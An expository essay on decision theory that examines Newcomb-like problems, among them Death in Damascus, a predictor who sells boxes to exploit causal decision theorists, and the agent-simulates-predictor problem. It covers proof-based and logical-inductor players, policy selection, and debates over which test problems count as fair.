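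Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let x be the man's probability that Death is in Damascus. CDT values the options as follows:

- going to Aleppo: 10x
- staying in Damascus: 10(1 − x)
- tossing the coin: 5 minus the fee

The first two values always average 5, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and that city has a higher value than the coin. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

Lu replies that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can foresee every human choice but not a coin toss. Lu considers several explanations and doubts that the intuition in favour of paying still holds under them, and suggests that causal theorists may simply reject that intuition.

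Schwarz gives a more detailed defence in a post also called *Dicing with death*. He points out that x changes as the man deliberates. A causal reasoner who follows each change will end up exactly undecided between the cities, and something other than reasoning must then break the tie. From the man's point of view, that tie-breaker is itself a chance device, and it costs nothing. The result depends on what Death can foresee:

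| What Death can foresee | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-breaker only | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, but only because the undecided man's indecision works like a free coin toss. EDT would also favour that toss if it were an option.

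Ahmed's case is in the third row. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there, since an undecided man can be sure that Death has foreseen how his indecision will end. The man would then do better to toss the merchant's coin. But if he were sure he would toss it, Death's location would no longer depend on where he ended up, so he could go straight to Aleppo with the same even chance and save the fee. No choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds this "a little awkward" and considers saying that decision theory has no advice here, or adding a rule for choosing among unstable options. He notes that tossing the coin is the best of those options on one natural measure.

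He also tries to weaken the intuition by making the sacrifice larger. Suppose the man must give up his arms to toss the coin. If he is confident that he will toss it, walking to Aleppo instead gives him the same chance of survival and lets him keep his arms. That is true, but only as long as he doesn't act on it, because if he is the kind of person who would walk to Aleppo at that point, Death will have predicted this and be waiting there.

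### Why would anyone buy the box?

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, show how a seller could profit from this kind of instability. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her predictions are 75% accurate, and he has no chance device whose outcome she can't foresee. The table shows the buyer's profit.

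| | She expected him to buy box 1 | She expected him to buy box 2 | She expected him to buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buys box 1** | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| **Buys box 2** | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| **Buys neither** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The player can make a $2 profit only if the predictor is wrong. As long as she predicts him correctly, he can at best break even.

Under CDT, he should buy a box. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she expected him to buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. The expected value of that box is at least $1.50, so his expected profit from buying it is at least 50 cents.

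Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding the money. It is worth 75 cents on average, so he loses an average of 25 cents. He will agree once he has paid, because his purchase is evidence of what she predicted. EDT considers this evidence before he buys, and FDT considers the connection between his choice and her prediction, so both recommend buying nothing.

The buyer's loss is harder for causal theorists to explain away than the two-boxer's smaller winnings. Lewis could say that the two-boxer never had a chance at the million, but the buyer knew he could keep his dollar. A seller also has a motive for making the offer, whereas nobody gains by handing out Newcomb's millions.

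She doesn't need to predict very well, either. If she were right only 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. Under CDT, he would value one of them at $1.05 or more, but the box he bought would be worth about 95 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors, where being predictable is just as harmful. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

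A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit in advance to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. He views his Tuesday purchase as an outsider would and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so under CDT he should pay the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

### What can causal theorists reply?

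One reply is that a rational buyer would make himself unpredictable. If he tossed a fair coin to choose a box, he would find $3 at least half the time and average a profit of 50 cents or more. But ordinary CDT never requires him to toss the coin. It permits a toss only when the two boxes look equally good, and then it also permits him to break the tie alphabetically, which the seller can predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a deterministic computer program is predictable to anyone who has its source code. They think it would be unsatisfactory to conclude that no such program could follow CDT.

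The seller can also penalise randomising. Nozick's penalty for it looked arbitrary in a predictor with no stake in the game, but a seller who loses money to coin-tossers has an obvious reason to impose it. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she *expects* a toss, a buyer who suspects this may stay away, which spoils her scheme. So Oesterheld and Conitzer let her watch him and empty the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing now causes a loss, so CDT rules it out and he goes back to picking a box himself. The contents of the boxes are no longer fixed before he acts, but a causal theorist has little reason to object, since the toss itself causes the penalty.

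Another reply concerns only the Monday offer. Causal theorists already accept that advice can change over time. CDT's advice changes once Newcomb's predictor has examined the player, because she can no longer influence the boxes' contents. EDT's advice also changes once she sees the contents, if both boxes are transparent. But by Monday the seller has already made her prediction, and the buyer learns nothing new about it before Tuesday. His advice to himself changes only because Tuesday's choice has become his present one. Someone who distrusts arguments about sequences of choices still has to explain the single offer.

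The remaining option is to change the theory. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help when the buyer has no coin, because none of his three options is ratifiable. Even buying neither box fails, since a buyer who is sure he will decline should conclude that both boxes are probably full. Choosing a whole plan on Monday would save him the 20 cents, but it makes no difference when there is only one decision. One version of this approach would also, oddly, have a player in Newcomb's problem take one box if she had a trivial decision to make the day before the predictor examined her, such as whether to eat a peppermint, because that earlier decision gives her a point from which to plan.

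Oesterheld and Conitzer find more promise in a buyer who doesn't commit himself to one set of probabilities. He considers several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Buying either box then looks like a bad deal, so he keeps his dollar. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more on every set of probabilities. A causal theorist can therefore refuse the seller without giving up two-boxing, but he refuses because he is cautious about the odds, not because he has inferred anything from his own choice. He would turn down the same boxes from a seller who couldn't predict his choice, if he were equally unsure how she had filled them.

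## What should the player do when it can compute the prediction?

A player who can compute the prediction doesn't need a coin. Suppose the predictor is a computer program, the player has a copy of it, and the player's computer is fast enough to run that copy before choosing. The player then knows whether the opaque box is full. It may well win only $1,000, even though it seems ideally placed to win $1,001,000.

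Gary Drescher posed this problem in April 2010, distilling it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Vladimir Slepnev published it the next year in *Example decision theory problem*, under the name "agent simulates predictor" (ASP). Drescher's predictor doesn't simulate the player, who has far more computing power. It relies on a general understanding of the player's decision theory and of how much the player can compute. The player follows Wei Dai's updateless theory, UDT, and can simulate the predictor in full detail. The reasoning then goes as follows:

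1. The player runs the simulation and learns what the predictor has forecast.
2. Having deduced the forecast, the player gives it a probability of 1. A probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever the player conditions on, including its own choice.
3. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better than taking one, so the player takes both.
4. The predictor can follow steps 1 to 3 without simulating anything. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

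The player's simulation shows an empty box, so the player takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The player and the predictor have each predicted the other correctly. A player too weak to run the simulation could have taken one box, as UDT normally recommends, and received $1 million, so the extra computing power costs the player $999,000.

This is awkward for UDT, because the player in ASP deduces the forecast, and UDT's rule sets aside only what the player observes. One commenter on Slepnev's post argued that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, would do equally badly in Newcomb's problem. It would get $1,000, because AIXI can easily work out whether the box is full and a good predictor can easily work out that AIXI will do this.

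### A contest between theorem provers

Slepnev made the problem precise by modeling the player and the predictor as programs that search for proofs. The player lists every proof up to some length M and takes the act for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor lists every proof up to a much smaller length N and fills the box according to what it can prove about the player's choice. To compensate for its shorter search, the predictor can assume as an extra axiom that the player's proof system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction.

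The predictor could not follow the player's calculations line by line in proofs that short, but it doesn't have to:

- The player has time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that the opaque box contains some amount X. It will therefore prove that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + $1,000.
- Suppose the player takes one box anyway. It must have found another proof, which says that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000.
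- If the player really does take one box, the two proofs give different values for the same payoff, and the player's system is inconsistent.
- The extra axiom rules this out, so the player will take both boxes.

Some commenters thought the extra axiom gave the predictor an unfair advantage. The player can't have a matching axiom about the predictor, because two systems that each assert the other's consistency are both inconsistent. Each could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows no consistent system of this kind can do. Without the axiom, the predictor may find no proof either way, and another commenter pointed out that the problem as stated doesn't specify what the predictor does in that case.

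### Two models with opposite results

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* fills this gap by having the predictor leave the box empty if it finds no proof. It also separates two advantages one party may have over the other: searching through more proofs and reasoning from stronger axioms.

The models use two standard systems. Peano arithmetic (PA) consists of the basic rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers, together with the principle that a statement holds for every number if it holds for zero and always carries over from one number to the next. ZFC is the set theory in which mathematicians can do almost all ordinary mathematics. It is stronger than PA and proves something PA can't, that PA is *sound*, which means that everything PA proves about numbers is true.

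Both results depend on a lemma. Let A be a program that outputs either 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that A stops within a certain number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

A outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that A outputs 1.

One direction holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves that A outputs 1, then A outputs 1. The other direction holds because A stops, so if A outputs 1, PA has a proof that consists of the whole run, written out step by step. That proof may be enormous, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists.

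In the first model, the player reasons in ZFC and can search only proofs up to a fixed length. The predictor reasons in PA but can search all proofs in PA, and it fills the box if it finds a proof that the player takes one box. The player looks for a proof that one of its acts would pay $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first act for which it finds such a proof. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

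1. By the lemma, ZFC proves that the player takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. PA's proving it is exactly the condition for a full box.
2. The player finds no proof of a $1,001,000 payoff. If it found one for taking both boxes, it would take both, the box would be empty and the payoff would be $1,000. ZFC could verify all of this and would contradict itself.
3. The player moves on to $1,000,000. One-boxing implies a full box, so it finds a proof that one-boxing pays that amount, and it takes one box.
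4. The player's deliberation is finite, so PA can write it out. The predictor finds the proof and fills the box.

The player gets $1,000,000 knowing only that the forecast will match its choice. It never learns the forecast by running the predictor, whose search has no fixed limit.

The second model swaps the proof systems. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, while the player searches all PA proofs, using the same list of payoffs. Because the predictor's search is finite, a PA proof can trace the whole search and establish its result. If the box is full, PA proves that it is full, and therefore that taking both pays $1,001,000. That payoff is first on the player's list, so the player takes both. If the box is empty, PA proves that too. The best payoff the player can then prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it still takes both.

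A short ZFC proof covers these two cases by applying the lemma with the predictor's program in place of A. The predictor therefore proves that the player will take both boxes, and it leaves the opaque one empty.

| | Player in ZFC, predictor in PA | Player in PA, predictor in ZFC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can search all of its proofs | Predictor | Player |
| What the player proves about the box | It is full if and only if the player takes one box | What it actually contains |
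| Can the player prove the predictor's system sound? | Yes | No |
| Player's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The third row of the table provides an objection to the second result. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the player can't rule out that the predictor's system proves falsehoods, which would make its forecasts worthless. Slepnev's player can't show that its predictor is trustworthy either. Perhaps a player with no grounds for trusting the predictor is right to take both boxes, just as it would be if the predictor were guessing.

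The objection has some force, because the swap changes two things at once. The player can now compute the prediction but has lost its reason to trust it, so the comparison doesn't show that computing power alone causes the loss. But distrust doesn't fully explain the player's reasoning. A player that was merely unsure about the predictor should be unable to prove what one-boxing would pay, whereas this player proves that one-boxing pays $0 and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000.

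### Losing to an equal

A player can lose in the same way without being stronger than the predictor. The clearest example uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before proofs are available. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on whether statements are true. The price of a statement serves as its probability, and the prices improve as trading goes on.

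In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a player chooses between 5 and 10. It gets a small reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one if the predictor expected it to take the 5. Player and predictor consult the same market at the same moment, so neither knows more than the other. The player occasionally picks an option at random to learn what the options it usually avoids would pay. But the forecast is a price the player can look up, and that price is the same whichever option is randomly picked, so taking the 10 always seems slightly better. The player comes to take the 10 almost every time and never gets the large reward.

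*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) expresses ASP for such a player in one line. Let P be the probability that the market assigned, one stage before the player acts, to its taking one box. The player's payoff is

1,000,000 × P + 1,000 (if it takes both boxes).

By the time the player acts, it knows P. If P is close to 1, one-boxing seems to pay about $1,000,000 and two-boxing about $1,001,000. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* tried to avoid this by using an earlier state of the market to estimate how the payoff depends on the choice. The later state would supply only facts that were independent of that choice according to the earlier state. The author soon added a warning that the article had "major flaws".

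*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) reaches a similar diagnosis in a more general treatment. It separates the part of a player that makes decisions from the part that holds beliefs, and asks what the second can predict about the first. If the part that holds beliefs is certain of the decision, it can't compare options, because the laws of probability don't determine what follows from an event of probability zero. If it is uncertain, the best choice depends heavily on how strongly the player believes the predictor knows more than she does about her own decision-making. A player who has just run the predictor has little reason to believe that.

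### Choosing before the calculation is done

If the loss comes from acting on the computed forecast, the player might do better to decide what to do before computing it. A reader of Slepnev's post asked what would happen if the player proved that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. The reply was that existing versions of the theory gave the player no way to respond to this discovery. Finding the long proof does no harm in itself, because a player that found it and then ignored it would get the million.

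Alex Mennen's *An Approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor Problem*, listed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's May newsletter (MIRI, 2016), proposes an algorithm that chooses its output early enough in its deliberation for the weaker predictor to simulate the process up to that point. Mennen intended it as the simplest procedure that would succeed for good reasons, but its limits soon emerged in discussion. If the player must also report the result of simulating the predictor, it has to decide about the boxes early and do the long calculation afterwards. Mennen replied that the algorithm would need to divide its output into parts and choose each part separately, with some rule of thumb for finding the right division.

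Mennen also had no proof that the algorithm takes one box when the predictor has stronger axioms. The player might treat its own two-boxing as evidence that those axioms are inconsistent. It would then expect the predictor to have made a mistake, and perhaps to have filled the box, in which case two-boxing would win the contents as well as the $1,000. He came to think that the algorithm would behave sensibly only if the player had limited trust in itself, and that limit would be disastrous in problems that require a series of decisions.

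A player can avoid dividing up its output if it chooses a whole policy early, since a policy can include instructions for using later calculations. The second example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why that matters. The player chooses between a 5 and a 10, and it knows whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, while a much stronger predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the player gets a large reward provided that the predictor expects it to take the 5 *when the bit is 0*. The best policy is to take the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1. But a player that starts from what it knows takes the 10 in both cases, because it can't get the large reward on a 0, and on a 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. Poker players face the same difficulty, because if someone bets low on every weak hand, opponents can tell when their hand is strong.

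UDT would ordinarily handle this by returning to the player's prior, the probabilities it held before learning the bit. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a logical inductor has no such prior, because its beliefs don't consist of initial probabilities plus a record of evidence.

Abram Demski's answer was to return to an earlier state of the market. He sketched the idea in *Predictable Exploration* and developed it a few weeks later. Let n be the stage at which the player has to act, and let f(n) be a much earlier stage, such as the logarithm of n. The method of abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, has two steps:

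1. Run the market only as far as stage f(n). Use its prices to estimate the expected payoff of each available policy, and select the best. A policy here is a program that takes the later state of the market as its input and gives an act as its output.
2. Run the market on to stage n, and do whatever the selected policy says.

In ASP, the predictor can run the market to some stage g(n) between f(n) and n, far enough to reproduce the choice of policy but not as far as the player eventually will. Suppose that at stage f(n) the market hasn't yet computed the forecast and assigns about a 99% probability to the predictor being right. One-boxing then has a much higher expected payoff, as in the ordinary problem, so the player selects a policy of one-boxing. The predictor reproduces this selection and fills the box. By stage n the player can tell that the box is full and that taking both would pay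 $1,001,000, but it follows its policy, takes one, and gets $1,000,000.

The early market would reject a policy of computing the forecast and taking both boxes if the opaque one is full, because it would expect the predictor to foresee that too. Randomising, as with a coin toss, gains the player a little if the predictor fills the box for anyone at least 95% likely to one-box and the policy keeps the chance of one-boxing just above that cutoff. Randomising loses money if the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence that the player will one-box.

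Early choice suits logical inductors better than players that rely on proofs. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes a PA player with far more time than its predictor, which uses PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. If the player searched only for a very short time, it could find an argument for one-boxing: there is a short proof that it takes one box, the predictor will find that proof, and so the box will be full. It wouldn't need to trust the predictor's axioms. But a player that always stopped so soon would do badly at every problem that rewards longer thought. To recognize that it should stop early in this problem, the player would have to stop early enough for the predictor to follow its choice, but late enough to have checked that the predictor reaches no false conclusions in the time it has. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that any proof length meets both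 conditions, because of limits on how far a proof system can prove that proofs like its own are reliable. A logical inductor can come to trust a stronger system without such a check, so there is quite probably a suitable time for it to stop. This also answers the objection about trust to the second proof-based model.

### How early is too early?

The method works only if f(n) falls inside that window. If the player chooses its policy too late, the market has already computed the forecast, and two-boxing looks better again. If it chooses too early, the prices are still close to arbitrary, and the player commits to a policy based on bad estimates. *Predictable Exploration* describes this as losing everything to "the madness of the early stages". Suppose n is a million and f(n) is its base-2 logarithm, which is about 20. A predictor that runs the market for a thousand stages can easily reproduce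 the player's choice of policy. But after only 20 stages, the market's estimates about boxes or predictors may still be very poor, and a predictor that can run only 10 stages still couldn't reproduce the choice.

The same trade-off appears in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands one way, the predictor asks the player for money. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays the player a larger sum, but only if it expects that the player would have handed over the money. Here the "coin" is a mathematical fact that is hard to compute. Demski's player agrees to pay as long as the market at stage f(n) can't yet compute the result. With a slower-growing f, the player also agrees to pay when the calculation is easier, but it takes more absurd possibilities seriously and learns sensible policies more slowly.

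Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because nothing in it says how to choose f. Readers suggested several ways to choose it, and none removed the difficulty:

- Stuart Armstrong asked whether the player could look for problems of this kind at the very beginning and decide on the spot. Demski answered that the market's initial beliefs are too poor to recognise such a problem or to know what to do about it.
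- Richard Ngo proposed letting a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), decide how to use stage f(n). Martín Soto replied that more layers give more protection against learning too much, but also give more power to a very early and very foolish stage.

Soto considers the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable". To stop thinking at the right point, the player would have to know which information to ignore. It could find that out only by thinking further, which means taking in that information, or by being lucky in its starting beliefs. Demski is less categorical and would like to rely on human intuitions about what an agent should ignore. He thinks mistakes in either direction could be serious for an AI. It might hand control to beings that, in our view, don't exist if it ignored too much, or miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does if it ignored too little.

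Even when the timing is right, the player can't reconsider its policy after stage f(n), however much it learns, unless the policy itself allows for that. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* concludes that a more convincing solution would let the player keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to abandon the one it had. Demski doubted that his approach could provide this.

Demski thinks no choice of f helps in a problem called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but if the player crosses only as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the player gets 0. Suppose the player could prove that crossing pays 0. It would then never select a policy of crossing, so it would cross only as an experiment, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would pay 0. The player has now shown that *if* it can prove that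 crossing pays 0, then crossing pays 0. By Löb's theorem, any system that proves a conditional of this form also proves its conclusion. So the player proves that crossing pays 0, and it stays put for 5. Choosing a policy earlier only postpones the discovery. Demski hadn't checked this argument in detail, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a comment that he didn't believe it, so it is weaker evidence against the method than the lack of a rule for choosing f.

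### Did the player decide earlier?

Some readers denied that ASP raises a new question. One commenter on Slepnev's post reasoned that the player's simulation can show a definite forecast only if the facts that fix the forecast also fix the player's decision. In that case the player's real choice came earlier, when its way of deciding took shape, and asking what it should have chosen then is just Newcomb's problem again. If the player hasn't made up its mind, the simulation shouldn't show a definite forecast either. Running it would only make the player more confident that the predictor is accurate, which is a reason to take one box.

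The second half of this argument doesn't work. The predictor's program produces a definite forecast whether or not the player feels undecided, and a player with enough computing power can find out what it is. The first half is more persuasive. One-boxers and two-boxers will disagree about ASP for the same reasons they disagree about the original problem. Someone who thinks the player should take both boxes once their contents are fixed will think so whether the player learns the contents by looking or by calculating.

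Someone designing a player, however, needs to know exactly when "earlier" is. Gauthier's farmer could form his intention before his neighbour decided whether to help, and a person who hears about Newcomb's predictor in advance can precommit. The player in ASP may first meet the problem when the boxes are already in front of it, so the only earlier moment is a point in its own deliberation. The commenter's argument implies that such a point exists but doesn't show how to find it, and a program that does even one calculation past that point may lose the million.

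## Is a weak predictor a fair test of a decision theory?

A player that loses a million dollars by thinking too long may have a faulty decision theory, or the problem may be one in which any good theory would lose. Anyone can invent a problem in which users of a particular theory do badly, such as Greene's demon, who kills everyone who uses CDT. Losing therefore counts against a theory only when the problem is fair.

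Yudkowsky and Soares define fairness more strictly than Greene does. They require that the player's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on the player's behaviour in that problem. The second condition excludes a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the payment depends on behaviour in a different problem. Newcomb's problem itself is fair by this definition. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but they admit that their notion of fairness still needs a formal definition.

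Two-boxers can define fairness differently. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that Newcomb's predictor penalises people for picking the most useful act available. Usefulness is a causal notion, so on this view the predictor singles out followers of CDT. If a fair payoff may depend only on acts the player has already performed, Newcomb's problem is unfair. The choice of definition can therefore determine in advance which theory wins.

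*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the usual restriction to fair problems with a symmetry argument. For every predictor that pays a million to followers of CDT, we can imagine another that pays a million to followers of FDT. If both get equal weight, they cancel out, and only the fair problems affect the comparison. But they may not deserve equal weight. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* points out that academic philosophers in the actual world will think you silly if you adopt FDT. We can imagine a world where they mock everyone else instead, but we don't live in it. The better reason to ignore the mockery is that it doesn't depend on how good FDT's advice is.

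### Targeting a theory without naming it

A problem can be biased against a decision theory even if players who act alike always get the same payoff. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, by drnickbone, describes such problems for timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), by Diffractor, gives a simple version called the "Evil problem". The player chooses between a plain box and a shiny one, which is itself worth $10. The predictor works out which box a follower of a chosen theory, such as UDT, would take, and puts $1,000 in the other.

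A follower of UDT knows that whichever box she takes will be empty, so she takes the shiny one and gains $10. Followers of other theories can work this out, so they take the plain box and get $1,000. Anyone who took the plain box would get $1,000, so the payoff depends only on the act. Tossing a coin doesn't always solve the problem, because the predictor can offer three boxes and put the money in the one that a follower of UDT is least likely to choose.

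*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a recipe for constructing such a problem for any decision theory, including CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT follower would. They think a fair comparison would have the CDT follower play against a copy of a CDT follower, but they don't know how to make this kind of substitution in general. Drnickbone asked why such problems should count as unfair if Newcomb's problem is fair, since causal decision theorists had already complained that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality.

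### Leong's challenge

In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong was inclined to agree that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the forecast depends on the decision and not on how the player reaches it. But the predictor in ASP can forecast a player reliably only if the player's procedure is simple enough. Suppose two players both take one box, one after a moment's thought and the other after a very long calculation. The predictor foresees the quick player's choice but may get the slow player's wrong, so the same decision could earn $1,000,000 or nothing.

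Leong accepted that unfair problems can be worth studying. The question was whether ASP belongs to a class of problems where one procedure should be able to get the best result every time.

Slepnev, who had published ASP, agreed that it doesn't seem fair "in spirit". He had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, which he regarded as basically equivalent:

- single-player games in extensive form, which means games drawn as a tree of choices and chance events
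- programs with access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop
- formulas in provability logic, which describes what a system such as PA can prove about provability

ASP fits none of the three, and Slepnev had found no fair class for ordinary programs without oracles. ASP probably doesn't fit because it depends on one party being able to calculate for longer than the other, and none of the three represents how long a player takes to think. An oracle answers immediately, and provability logic represents whether a proof exists but not how long it is.

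Trying to draw a tree for ASP shows what a tree leaves out. The player learns the forecast and then chooses, so it has four possible plans: always take one box, always take both, do what the predictor expected, or do the opposite. The last two don't determine a forecast, so the tree needs an extra assumption. If the predictor expects two-boxing from anyone with either of those plans, always taking one box earns $1,000,000 and no other plan earns more than $1,000. The problem now looks fair, but only because the tree assumes that the predictor can recognise every player's plan, which Leong objected a weak predictor can't do.

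Jessica Taylor answered that ASP looks fair when it is part of a long series. In her version, the player and the predictor both know what happened in every earlier round, and the predictor is a logical inductor. If the player keeps following some policy, the predictor eventually learns it, so "only the policy matters, not the source code." This answers Leong for the later rounds, but it doesn't show that a single encounter is fair when the predictor has seen nothing comparable.

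### Does fairness matter if the problem is real?

Wei Dai thought a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. Newcomb's problem captures part of what makes cooperation difficult, and he believed that Drescher had derived ASP from a bargaining game in which the better predictor does worse. Leong replied that real problems can be unfair. In some games, becoming too rational gives the other players a reason to get rid of you, and Leong thought that being harmed by greater predictive power in ASP was the same kind of misfortune.

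Leong also suspected that no theory could do well in ASP without doing worse elsewhere. Dai disagreed and suggested combining two theories, one good at problems like ASP and one good at everything else. The combined procedure would first work out which kind of problem it faced and then use the appropriate theory. But working that out takes calculation, and a player in ASP can lose by calculating too much before it decides. Dai's proposal therefore needs a way to recognise the problem with so little calculation that the weaker predictor can still predict what the player will do.

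A result in provability logic gives Leong some support. Consider two problems with the same two acts, A and B. In one, the player gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it does A. In the other, it gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it does B. A player that always does A wins the first, and a player that always does B wins the second. But no player that makes its decision entirely by consulting what PA can prove wins both:

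1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement. Such a player would then get the same answers to all its questions in both problems, so it would act the same way in both.
2. A proof that it does A in one problem and B in the other would therefore also prove that PA is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove that unless it is inconsistent.

The player may choose correctly in both problems, but PA can't prove that it does. This shows that recognising the problem isn't always enough, since the predictor must also be able to establish that the player will recognise it. The result covers only players of this kind and predictors limited to PA, so it doesn't rule out Dai's combined procedure in general.

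Dai doubted that defining a class of fair problems was useful. He wanted a theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems that people and AIs will actually face. Leong answered that one such class had led to CDT and another to timeless decision theory, and that this theoretical work is separate from designing practical procedures for an unfair world.

### A definition that admits ASP

Taylor pointed out that asymptotic decision theory (ADT) comes with a definition of fairness that includes ASP. ADT is a theory for players that face a long series of problems and use a logical inductor to estimate payoffs. It represents each problem as a function, called an embedder, with a slot for a strategy. Given a strategy, the function returns the payoff. The player starts with a list of embedders that might describe its situation and proceeds as follows:

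1. It puts itself in the slot of each embedder and discards any whose expected payoff differs from what it expects to get in reality.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates how much it could get by copying the strategy that does best there.
3. It picks the embedder that promises the most and copies the best strategy for it.

In ASP, the forecast changes with the strategy in the slot. The predictor can easily predict "always take one box", so that strategy earns about $1,000,000, while "always take both" earns $1,000. A player with the correct embedder therefore learns to take one box. The logical inductor player described earlier compared acts while holding the forecast fixed, which always made two-boxing look $1,000 better.

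Under ADT's original definition, a problem is fair if all players that choose the same action get the same result. Leong's quick and slow one-boxers would violate this condition in a single round if the predictor misjudged the slow one. Over many rounds, they might not, because the predictor can learn that both take one box. But ADT's original guarantee of good performance also required other conditions, such as payoffs that vary continuously with the strategy. These conditions excluded most games, even predicting a given sequence of bits.

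In *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, Demski considered whether ADT succeeds in ASP for the same reason that it fails elsewhere. ADT assumes that if it copies another player's strategy, it will be treated as that player would be. A player that reasoned more realistically would conclude that two-boxing pays more on this occasion, and so would lose the million. Demski wasn't satisfied with this diagnosis and thought the check in step 1 was more to blame, but he suspected that a stricter check might turn ADT into something like the ordinary logical inductor player.

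The Evil problem is also fair under the original definition. When that problem targets ADT's method of copying the best strategy, a player using the method ends up taking each box about half the time. The player estimates that always taking the same box, whichever one it is, would earn about $500 on average, because the money is in each box about half the time. But the money is never in the box the player takes, so the player averages only about $5, from the rounds in which it takes the shiny box.

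Diffractor therefore proposed calling a problem fair if it is "regret-free", meaning that the player never wishes it had been optimising for some other problem. The Evil problem fails this test, but a version in which the predictor puts the money in whichever box the *actual* player won't take passes. Everyone then gets either $10 or nothing, which resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that each theory should face its own copy.

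The new definition isn't neutral, though, because it still allows problems stacked against other theories, as Diffractor noted. One could define fairness separately for each player, but then simple players could call ordinary games "unfair relative to me". Diffractor also conjectured that ADT would do at least as well as copying the best strategy for the true problem, as long as every embedder on its list was regret-free. The follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, shows that the conjecture as stated fails in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

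### When is a predictor too weak to matter?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy was never convinced that ASP is fair when the predictor relies on logic rather than experience. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she recalled a half-serious joke about a "predictor" for the prisoner's dilemma. Its program is the single line "return DEFECT", with a code comment that reads "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." Computers ignore comments, so the program defects against everybody, but the comment's forecast is right whenever the other player defects. Kosoy concluded that the idea of a weak predictor becomes absurd at its limit, and might become absurd sooner.

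Demski agreed that some predictors must be so weak that the player shouldn't care about them. He was willing to stop requiring a decision theory to succeed in the purely logical versions of ASP, and to use instead versions with a predictor that learns. He still thought it notable that one can construct such similar problems in logic and in learning theory.

Kosoy also doubted that a player could be much more powerful than a predictor that is likely to be right the first time they meet. Such a player could compute the forecast and do the opposite. Demski answered that the player could do this but has no particular reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. His answer is right, because defying every forecast doesn't get the player the million, but it shows only that such a predictor is possible. The player would still need some reason to believe that it had met one.

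The counterpart of "return DEFECT" in Newcomb's problem is the predictor Stalnaker had in mind, which expects everyone to take both boxes. EDT and CDT already agree on taking both boxes against this predictor, and nobody loses the million by doing so, because it was never available.

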